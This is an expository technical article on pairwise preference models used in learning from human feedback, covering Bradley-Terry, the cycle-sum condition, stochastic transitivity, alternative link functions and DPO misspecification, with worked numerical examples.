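# Pairwise preference models beyond Bradley-Terry: what they can and cannot represent when learning from human feedback

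## What is a pairwise preference model, and what does Bradley-Terry assume?

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second. Developers use these models to train language models on human feedback. People compare a language model's answers two at a time, developers fit a preference model to these comparisons, and further training makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score and computes the probability from the difference between the two scores.

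The whole training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), other parts teach the model to follow instructions or reward it for answers that a program can check. RLHF covers qualities that no program can check and that people recognise more easily than they define, such as tone and style.

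### The data, and why they are comparisons

One record consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgment. Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Response A suggests one practice run and then some rest, while response B tells the user to stop overthinking it. A judge reads both and picks A. This tells us that the judge preferred A to B, but not whether A is a good answer.

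Developers often collect several judgments at once. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. In some interfaces, judges also rate how strongly they prefer the winner on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

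Asking people which of two answers is better avoids some problems with asking for a mark out of ten. Two people may agree about which answer is better and still use the scale differently, and one person's standards may drift over an afternoon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested simulated judges that reported either a clip's true total reward or only which of two clips had more. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games.

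*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests human judgment more directly. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on five aesthetic dimensions and also compared them in pairs. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for none, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, which could by itself produce a steadier ranking, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. The panels were small and judged only paintings, so the size of the gap may not carry over to chatbot answers.

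Comparisons have drawbacks too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, reports that side-by-side judgment can amplify small and often unimportant differences, such as tone, and can produce contradictory rankings. Comparisons also yield no absolute scale, so Zhao and colleagues had to bring back a set of ratings on which the experts agreed before they could place their rankings on the 1-to-5 scale.

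Judges also don't always agree on a comparison. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A rule that assigns one winner to each pair would discard that disagreement, which is a reason to model the probability that each option wins.

### From scores to a probability

The Bradley-Terry model begins with a positive number for each item, its strength. The chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. It is usually more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, which can take any value, positive or negative. In language-model work this logarithm is the scalar reward, written $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The formula becomes

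$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers A to B, given the prompt. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero.

In the example of the nervous speaker, if A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the model predicts that judges prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. If a third response C, which recounts the history of public speaking, has a reward of 0, the model predicts that judges prefer B to C with the same probability and A to C with probability $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88.

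The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is zero for an even chance, positive above it and negative below. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a preference is exactly the difference between the two rewards. In the example, A beats B with log-odds 1 and B beats C with log-odds 1, so A must beat C with log-odds 2. Anyone who uses the formula therefore assumes that a single scale accounts for the *rate* at which judges choose each response over each other one, which is a stronger assumption than that the responses can be ranked.

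In 1927, Thurstone proposed that people compare things using impressions that fluctuate along an inner scale. His model closely resembles Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley-Terry formula itself to Zermelo's work on chess in the late 1920s. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In 1959, Luce derived it from the axiom that the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on which other options are available. Christiano and colleagues brought it into deep reinforcement learning in 2017 and compared their learned rewards to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings also predicts who will win.

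### Fitting the scores

Nobody observes rewards, only choices, so the rewards have to come from the data. The standard method is maximum likelihood: find the rewards under which the recorded choices were most probable. For a record in which the judge chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all records. With the rewards above, a judge who picks A over B adds a loss of about 0.31, and a judge who picks B over A adds about 1.31. Training moves the two rewards apart or together in proportion to how improbable the model thought the recorded choice, so a surprising judgment moves them more than an expected one. If 100 judges compare only A and B, and 73 choose A, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by $\log(73/27)$, or almost exactly 1.

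Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is ordinary logistic regression. Each comparison becomes a row of data with +1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 for all the rest, and the fitted coefficients are the scores (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). A language-model developer cannot keep one coefficient for each response, because almost every response is new, so a neural network computes the score, called the reward, from the text. This network is usually a language model with a small added linear layer, which turns the model's internal representation at the last token of the response (a long vector of numbers) into one number. The resulting reward model can score responses that no judge has seen.

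Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a model with 6 billion parameters. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. They got better results by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They also trained reward models on data from four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth. The models correctly predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

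The data determine the rewards only up to a constant, which can differ for each prompt because judges compare only responses to the same prompt. Replacing 2, 1 and 0 in the example with 102, 101 and 100 leaves every difference unchanged, and therefore every predicted probability and the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as an equivalence between reward functions that differ only by some function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, since they give identical preference probabilities. A reward of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero, but a single shift sets only one overall constant and does not fix the offsets between prompts.

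### What the scores are for

In RLHF the reward model stands in for the judge. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has drifted from the second, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it learned from. A constant added for each prompt does not change the best policy, so the ambiguity just described does no harm here. The size of the gaps between rewards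 does matter: doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. The procedure can be very effective. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Its starting point is that the objective has a known solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy:

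$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains goes straight into the loss given earlier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right).$$

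Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the chosen response ten times as likely as before and the rejected response half as likely. The difference inside the brackets is then about 0.3, so the implied probability of the recorded choice is about 0.57. DPO does not need a separate reward network, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it also cannot represent a pattern of preferences that no set of scalar rewards can reproduce.

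### The parts of the model

Bradley-Terry combines several choices that a designer could make separately. To see them, write a pairwise preference model in the more general form

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = F\big(s(x,A,B)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the preference score, a positive or negative number for the ordered pair, and $F$ is the link function, an increasing function that turns the score into a probability. The score is computed from a vector that a feature map produces from a response or a pair of responses.

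| Part | In a Bradley-Terry reward model | One possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Link function | Logistic function | Normal distribution function |
| Feature map | A vector computed from the prompt and one response | A vector computed from both responses together |
| Form of the score | Difference between two scalar rewards | A product of two vectors, one for each response |

Even the early work departed slightly from the first column. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. This changes the link function so that it levels off at 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1.

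Most such changes should preserve skew-symmetry, which means that swapping the responses changes only the sign of the score. If the score for A against B is 1.5, the score for B against A should be −1.5. With a logistic link, skew-symmetry guarantees that the probabilities for the two orders sum to one. A difference between two rewards is automatically skew-symmetric.

Skew-symmetry alone does not require the preference score to be a difference between two rewards. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as the log-odds of the preference and treats the difference between two rewards as a special case. Its main example of what the special case excludes is a cycle, or intransitive preference, in which judges usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores of 1 for each of those three pairs are skew-symmetric, but no three rewards can produce them,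 since A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Rankings can hide such a pattern, because one judge who puts nine responses in order cannot record a cycle among them even if separate comparisons would have revealed one.

Comparing how expressive two models are here means comparing which sets of preference probabilities each can match exactly with some setting of its parameters. Fang and colleagues point out that $n$ items form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own probability, while Bradley-Terry has only $n-1$ free parameters once the additive constant is fixed. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 parameters.

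How easily a model learns is separate from which preferences it can represent. A table with one entry for each of the 45 pairs of ten responses can match any pattern of preferences among them, but filling it in takes many judgments of every pair, and it can't predict anything about an eleventh response. Bradley-Terry can match far fewer patterns, but it can predict which of two responses people will prefer even if nobody has compared them, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them.

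## Exactly which preferences can Bradley-Terry represent?

Bradley-Terry can represent a set of preferences if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. For responses A, B and C, this cycle sum, which mathematicians call the curl, is the log-odds that A beats B, plus the log-odds that B beats C, plus the log-odds that C beats A.

Write $f(A,B)$ for the log-odds that judges prefer A to B on a given prompt, so that $f(B,A) = -f(A,B)$. The condition is

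$$f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = 0 \quad \text{for all } A, B, C.$$

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. If rewards exist, the sum is $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A)$, which is zero. Conversely, if every cycle sum is zero, we can choose any response O as a reference and define each response's reward as its log-odds against O, so that $r_A = f(A,O)$. The triangle of A, B and O gives $f(A,B) + f(B,O) + f(O,A) = 0$. Rearranging gives $f(A,B) = f(A,O) - f(B,O) = r_A - r_B$, which is Bradley-Terry.

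The second half of the proof uses only triangles that contain O, so with ten responses it is enough to check the 36 triangles that contain one chosen response, rather than all 120. This matches the earlier count, where 45 probabilities and 9 free parameters leave 36 equations to satisfy. Real preferences will almost never satisfy all of them exactly, so it is usually more useful to measure how far they are from satisfying them. The condition also assumes that no preference is unanimous. If every judge always prefers A to B, the log-odds are infinite, and finite rewards can bring the predicted probability close to 1 but never exactly to 1.

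### A consistent ranking that Bradley-Terry cannot fit

Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds add, so odds multiply, and the odds that A beats C must be 49 to 9, a probability of about 84.5%.

Now suppose that judges actually prefer A to C 75% of the time. There is nothing strange about these judges. They usually prefer A to both other responses and B to C, and their preference is strongest for the pair that is furthest apart in the ranking. But the cycle sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.10, or about 0.60, so no rewards reproduce the three rates. Bradley-Terry can therefore fail without any cycle. (A different link function can fit these rates, as the next section explains.)

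If judges instead preferred C to A 70% of the time, the preferences would form a cycle and the sum would be 2.54. Both cases violate the condition, but the cycle does so by much more.

Psychologists and economists use several weaker conditions, known as stochastic transitivity, to describe how consistent a set of choices is. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, each condition sets a minimum for how often A beats C. The table uses the definitions in the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) and adds Bradley-Terry for comparison.

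| Condition | How often A must beat C | If the other rates are 70% and 70% | If they are 60% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the smaller rate | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the larger rate | At least 70% | At least 80% |
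| Bradley-Terry | The odds multiply | Exactly 84.5% | Exactly 85.7% |

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, states explicitly that weak stochastic transitivity only requires "usually preferred to" to be a consistent ordering. It therefore rules out only cycles. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to a more intuitive condition: the items can be ranked so that a higher-ranked item does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every fixed opponent. In the 75% case, A beats C more often than B does, and A loses to B less often than C does, so the preferences satisfy this condition.

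The classes are nested. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) sets out the whole hierarchy, which in the terms used here is

$$\text{Bradley-Terry} \subset \text{score difference, any link} \subset \text{strong} \subset \text{moderate} \subset \text{weak} \subset \text{all preferences}.$$

Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, is one of the smaller classes, like Bradley-Terry. The 75% case belongs to every class except Bradley-Terry. If A beat C only 60% of the time, the preferences would still satisfy weak transitivity, but not moderate or strong transitivity.

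Weak transitivity rules out less than moderate or strong transitivity, but it gives almost no help in estimating the probabilities. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under strong transitivity, the worst-case estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. Under moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error stays above a fixed constant however large n is.

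### Ordering without additivity

Competitive games provide the clearest examples of players who can be ordered but whose log-odds don't add up. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, is Bradley-Terry on a different numerical scale. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which the order is obvious but Elo can still get it wrong.

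In one game from this family, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 should rank first. But when all pairs meet equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks players by their average win rate, which is 55% for player 1 and 70% for player 2. The fit therefore ranks player 2 first and predicts that player 1 beats player 2 only 39% of the time.

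This game satisfies moderate but not strong transitivity, because player 1 does worse than player 2 against player 3. If strong transitivity holds and all pairs meet equally often, the reversal can't happen, because a higher-ranked player does at least as well against every opponent and so has the higher average. Bradley-Terry then ranks the players correctly, though its probabilities may be wrong.

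Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$. When all the consistencies are positive, the log-odds that player i beats player j are

$$v_i v_j (u_i - u_j).$$

The stronger player is always the favourite, but the chance of winning depends on both players' consistency. A very consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If all the consistencies equal 1, the model is the same as Elo. With other consistencies, the model can fit the 75% case exactly, for example with strengths of 1.31, 0 and −1.31 and consistencies of 0.65, 1 and 0.65 for A, B and C.

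They fitted this model to 4.7 million online chess games between highly rated players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. For chess, the model found a fully consistent order when they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II looked less orderly, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. In a separate test on games between computer programs, their method predicted hidden results better than Elo, but the gains were largest in games that experts consider cyclic, such as simplified poker. The gains therefore don't cleanly measure how often real games are ordered but non-additive.

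### Drawing winners and losers independently

Bradley-Terry holds exactly for a dataset if, for each prompt, the winner comes from one distribution and the loser comes independently from another (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

The running example can come from such a process. Suppose the winner is A, B or C with probabilities 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21, and the loser is A, B or C with probabilities 0.21, 0.30 and 0.49. A record in which A beats B then has probability 0.49 × 0.30 = 0.147, and the reverse has probability 0.30 × 0.21 = 0.063, so A wins 70% of the records that compare A with B. The same calculation gives 70% for B against C. For A against C, the two probabilities are 0.49² and 0.21², so A wins 84.5% of the time, as Bradley-Terry requires.

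The reward in this setting is a log density ratio, the logarithm of a response's probability among winners divided by its probability among losers:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

The reward is log(0.49/0.21), or 0.85, for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C. It measures how much more typical a response is of winners than of losers. A developer could guarantee that Bradley-Terry holds by drawing all winners from a strong language model and, independently, all losers from a weak one. But the reward would then measure how much more likely the strong model is to write a given response than the weak model is, which may not be what people value in a response.

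The converse is weaker. If a set of preferences fits Bradley-Terry, some process with independent winners and losers would produce the same preferences, but the actual dataset need not have come from such a process. Usually, a developer samples two responses and a judge picks one, which generally makes the winner and loser dependent even if the judge follows Bradley-Terry perfectly. Dependence alone therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong.

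Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign. For example, if someone writes each winning response in a dataset by editing the losing one, the two will closely resemble each other. They also acknowledge that independence is hard to test in data as complex as text.

### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Bradley-Terry is misspecified when no rewards reproduce the true preference probabilities. Training still produces rewards in that case. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and successful optimisation, these are the rewards whose predictions come closest to the truth in a particular sense. Up to a constant factor, the training loss equals

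$$\text{constant} + \sum_{\{A,B\}} w_{AB}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{AB} \,\|\, \hat{p}_{AB}\big),$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the true probability that A beats B, $\hat{p}_{AB}$ is the model's prediction and $w_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons that involve this pair. The Kullback-Leibler divergence here is the extra loss per judgment from using the predicted probability instead of the true one. The fit is therefore a projection: it selects the nearest point in the Bradley-Terry family, and the definition of "nearest" depends on which pairs people compared.

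The 75% case shows how much this matters. Every row below describes a fit to the same judges with unlimited data.

| Comparisons collected | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| All pairs equally often | 66% | 66% | 79% |
| A with C ten times as often as each other pair | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| A never with C | 70% | 70% | 84.5% |

In the last row, the model fits all its data perfectly, so the developer has no sign that anything is wrong. The error appears only when someone uses the model to compare A with C. If the preferences satisfied Bradley-Terry, all the fits would agree.

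With more responses, the choice of which pairs to compare can even make Bradley-Terry reverse an order that satisfies strong transitivity. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60%, B beats C 55%, C beats D 55%, and A and B each beat D 90% of the time. If judges compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D, Bradley-Terry matches all three rates exactly but predicts that A beats B only 17% of the time, instead of 55%.

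Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result with artificial data by adding small cycles to preferences that fit Bradley-Terry, chosen so that no response gained or lost on balance. The 75% case has the same structure. Shifting the equal-comparison fit of 66%, 66% and 79% by four percentage points towards A over B, B over C and C over A gives the true rates. Each response gains against one opponent what it loses against the other, so its average and the fitted rewards stay the same.

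The results matched the theory. As the number of comparisons grew to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target with and without the added cycles. But the extra comparisons did not remove the misspecification, and the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.6 percentage points with the cycles, compared with 2.8 without them.

### Why a larger network does not help

Using a neural network to compute the rewards doesn't get around the problem, because the differences between rewards still cancel around a triangle.

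Wills and colleagues work out how much is lost as a result. They define the triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$, as the squared cycle sum for three independently drawn responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and responses. Squaring stops positive and negative sums from cancelling out. The triangle-curl is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds, except possibly in cases with probability zero.

They then relate it to the excess loss, which is how much worse a model's average loss is than the loss from predicting the true probabilities. If the model can use any rewards at all, the smallest excess loss it can reach satisfies

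$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I} \;\le\; \text{smallest excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

The lower bound applies only if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, for some positive $\delta$.

The argument starts by setting each response's reward to its average log-odds against a randomly drawn opponent. In the 75% case, with all three responses equally likely, these rewards are 0.65, 0 and −0.65. The difference in rewards for each pair misses the pair's log-odds by 0.20, a third of the cycle sum, and no other rewards have a smaller average squared error. The argument then converts errors in log-odds into loss. An error of size $e$ adds at most $e^2/8$ to the loss, because the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4. It also adds at least some minimum amount as long as the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

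In the 75% case, the triangle-curl is 0.079. This gives an upper bound of 0.0033, and a lower bound of 0.0005 if predictions stay between 20% and 80%. The actual minimum is 0.0027. If C instead beats A 70% of the time, the minimum is 0.055, about twenty times as large.

In the 75% case, the best fit still ranks every pair correctly, and only the probabilities are wrong. In the cycle, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts a probability of 50% for every pair. Wrong probabilities can matter in RLHF even when the ranking is correct, because the size of the gaps between rewards affects the policy that training produces.

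A real network adds an approximation error because it may be too small to compute the best rewards. Wills and colleagues show that, for a standard type of network, this error shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper or wider, provided the best rewards vary smoothly with the input. The triangle-curl term stays the same because it depends only on the judges' preferences. If the scores are also capped and the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the lower bound holds for networks of every size.

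Limited data cause a further error, which can grow with the size of the network and also depends on the choice of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 82.2%, and the model trained on UltraFeedback did best. The researchers attribute the differences partly to how well each training set covered the distinctions that mattered in the test.

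This method cannot yet estimate the structural error from a dataset. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from real comparisons to future work, and their results do not cover unanimous preferences.

### DPO's separate problem

DPO can fail even when every cycle sum is zero. It expresses rewards through the policy's probabilities, so it can learn only the rewards that some available policy implies. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the case where the true rewards are not among them.

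Their main example has three responses, A, B and C, which can keep their earlier rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The judges follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The policy starts by choosing each response a third of the time. It has only one adjustable number, $\theta$, which makes the probabilities of A, B and C proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so the policy can favour B over C only by making A less likely.

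If nearly all the comparisons are between B and C, DPO correctly learns that B is better than C and raises $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of A, the best response. With $\beta = 1$ and only B–C comparisons, the probability of A falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. If most comparisons were between A and B, training would move $\theta$ the other way and favour A. Here too the result is a projection that depends on which pairs people compared, but the cause is the narrow set of policies. A more flexible policy would fix this problem, but even the most flexible policy can't make DPO fit a non-zero cycle sum.

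Gopalan and colleagues also show that two-stage RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate, because the second stage optimises average reward directly and doesn't end up below the starting policy. They propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to each response's implied reward during training, so that DPO can learn rewards its policy could not otherwise express. When they trained the openly available language model Llama 3.1 8B on part of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, it answered 52.0% of the remaining questions correctly with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. Each correction is still a single number for one response, so AuxDPO can't represent a cycle either.

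## What does a different link function add?

A different link function can fit some consistently ordered preferences that Bradley-Terry cannot, including the 70%, 70% and 75% rates in the running example. It cannot fit a cycle. If judges usually prefer A to B and B to C, it also cannot fit a win rate for A against C that is lower than the higher of the other two rates.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) writes the general form as $P(A \succ B) = F(r_A - r_B)$. Each response still has a single reward, and only the curve $F$ changes.

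### Where link functions come from

Thurstone's model explains why preferences might have this form. Each time a judge reads a response, they form an impression of it, and economists call the strength of that impression the response's utility. The utility is the response's reward plus noise that varies between readings. The judge picks the response with the higher utility.

If each response is judged by its reward plus random noise, response A beats response B whenever the noise in B's favour is smaller than A's lead in reward. The link function gives the probability of this for any given lead, and it is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms. Independent normal noise with the same spread for every response gives Thurstone's normal link. Gumbel noise, which has a skewed bell shape, gives the logistic link. Cauchy noise gives a link with much heavier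 tails, because very large errors are fairly common.

To compare links, we can use a formula from Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Reward gaps add, so two rates determine the third:

$$P(A \succ C) = F\Big(F^{-1}\big(P(A \succ B)\big) + F^{-1}\big(P(B \succ C)\big)\Big).$$

With the normal link, a rate of 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.524. Doubling the gap to 1.049 gives a rate of about 85%. The table shows the same calculation for other links.

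| Link | A beats C, if the other rates are 70% | A beats C, if the other rates are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, capped at 0 and 1 | 90% | 100% |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 85.3% | 99.5% |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Logistic, with 10% random guessing | 83.4% | 94.7% |
| Cauchy | 80.8% | 94.9% |
| Logistic, with 48% random guessing | 75% | Cannot fit 90% |

The normal and logistic links differ by less than one percentage point in both columns, so switching between them rarely matters. None of the usual links gives 75%, which requires a curve that flattens soon after 70%. If judges guess at random about 48% of the time, the link levels off at 24.2% and 75.8%, and rewards of 2.06, 0 and −2.06 reproduce all three rates.

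But the same link has to fit every pair. If judges preferred some other response to C 90% of the time, this link could not fit that rate. A more flexible curve could flatten near 75% and rise again for larger gaps. With only three responses, some increasing curve will fit all three rates whenever the rate for A against C is higher than the other two, so one set of three responses is weak evidence for any particular link.

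### What no increasing link can fit

Suppose instead that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C only 65% of the time. No increasing link can fit these rates. Since A usually beats B and B usually beats C, $r_A > r_B > r_C$. The gap between $r_A$ and $r_C$ is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is larger than either of them. An increasing link gives a higher probability for a larger gap, so A would have to beat C more than 70% of the time.

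By the same argument, every such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The converse is false, and *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* gives a counterexample with four cars. Each entry shows how often buyers prefer the car in the row to the car in the column.

| | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Car 2 | | 87.5% | 100% |
| Car 3 | | | 62.5% |

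A higher-ranked car does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so strong transitivity holds. But buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 more often than car 3 to car 4, so under any link

$$r_1 - r_2 > r_3 - r_4.$$

Adding $r_2 - r_3$ to both sides gives $r_1 - r_3 > r_2 - r_4$. Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, yet the rates are 87.5% and 100%.

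Buyers who care about both fuel economy and comfort could produce this table. Suppose the cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and comfort follows the same order. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise takes the more comfortable one. The buyer then chooses between cars 2 and 4 on fuel economy, but between cars 1 and 3 on comfort. A single reward for each car cannot represent which quality decides a given comparison.

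The contradiction remains if the rates change by up to about three percentage points, so the example does not depend on unanimous preferences. The problem also persists with more items. For any number of items from four upwards, there are strongly transitive preferences whose average squared distance from every link model stays above the same fixed constant.

### Letting the noise vary

A link model assumes that the noise has the same spread for every pair. Thurstone's general model drops this assumption. The utility of response A has mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$, and the utilities of two responses may have a correlation $\rho$. The probability becomes

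$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{d(A,B)}\right), \qquad d(A,B)^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $d(A,B)$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities.

Suppose A and B are both sensible advice for the nervous speaker, while C is now a joke that judges find charming on one reading and irritating on the next. Let their utilities be independent, with means 1.6, 1 and 0 and standard deviations 0.31, 0.35 and 1.88. Then A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time. A is only slightly better than B, but judges see the difference reliably because their impressions of both vary little. Their impression of C varies so much that C sometimes beats even a much better response.

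Correlated noise can have a similar effect. If A and B differ by one sentence, a mood that makes a judge like one will make the judge like the other too, so the noise mostly cancels and the slightly better response wins nearly every time.

There is still a limit. Write $m$ for the smaller of the two ratios for A against B and B against C, and suppose both are positive. Then

$$\mu_A - \mu_C \;\ge\; m\,\big(d(A,B) + d(B,C)\big) \;\ge\; m\, d(A,C).$$

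The second step is the triangle inequality, which holds because the utility difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. Dividing by $d(A,C)$ shows that the rate at which A beats C is at least the smaller of the other two rates, which is moderate transitivity. The model therefore still cannot represent the 65% case, where the smaller rate is 70%. It cannot represent a cycle either, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

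*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies the class of models in which choice depends on the difference in utility between two options divided by a distance between them. Halff proposed this formula in 1976, according to He and Natenzon (2024). The class includes Thurstone's model with unequal and correlated noise, and several standard economic models such as nested logit, which groups similar options together. The 2023 paper proves that moderate transitivity is the only restriction the class places on pairwise choices, apart from borderline cases in which A's rate against B differs from B's rate against C and A's rate against C exactly equals the smaller of the two.

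He and Natenzon regard this as a useful compromise between fitting choices and predicting them. However, as the previous section showed, moderate transitivity alone does not make the worst-case error shrink as the number of items grows. A developer who wants good predictions would have to restrict the distances further, for instance by giving each response one standard deviation and assuming independence.

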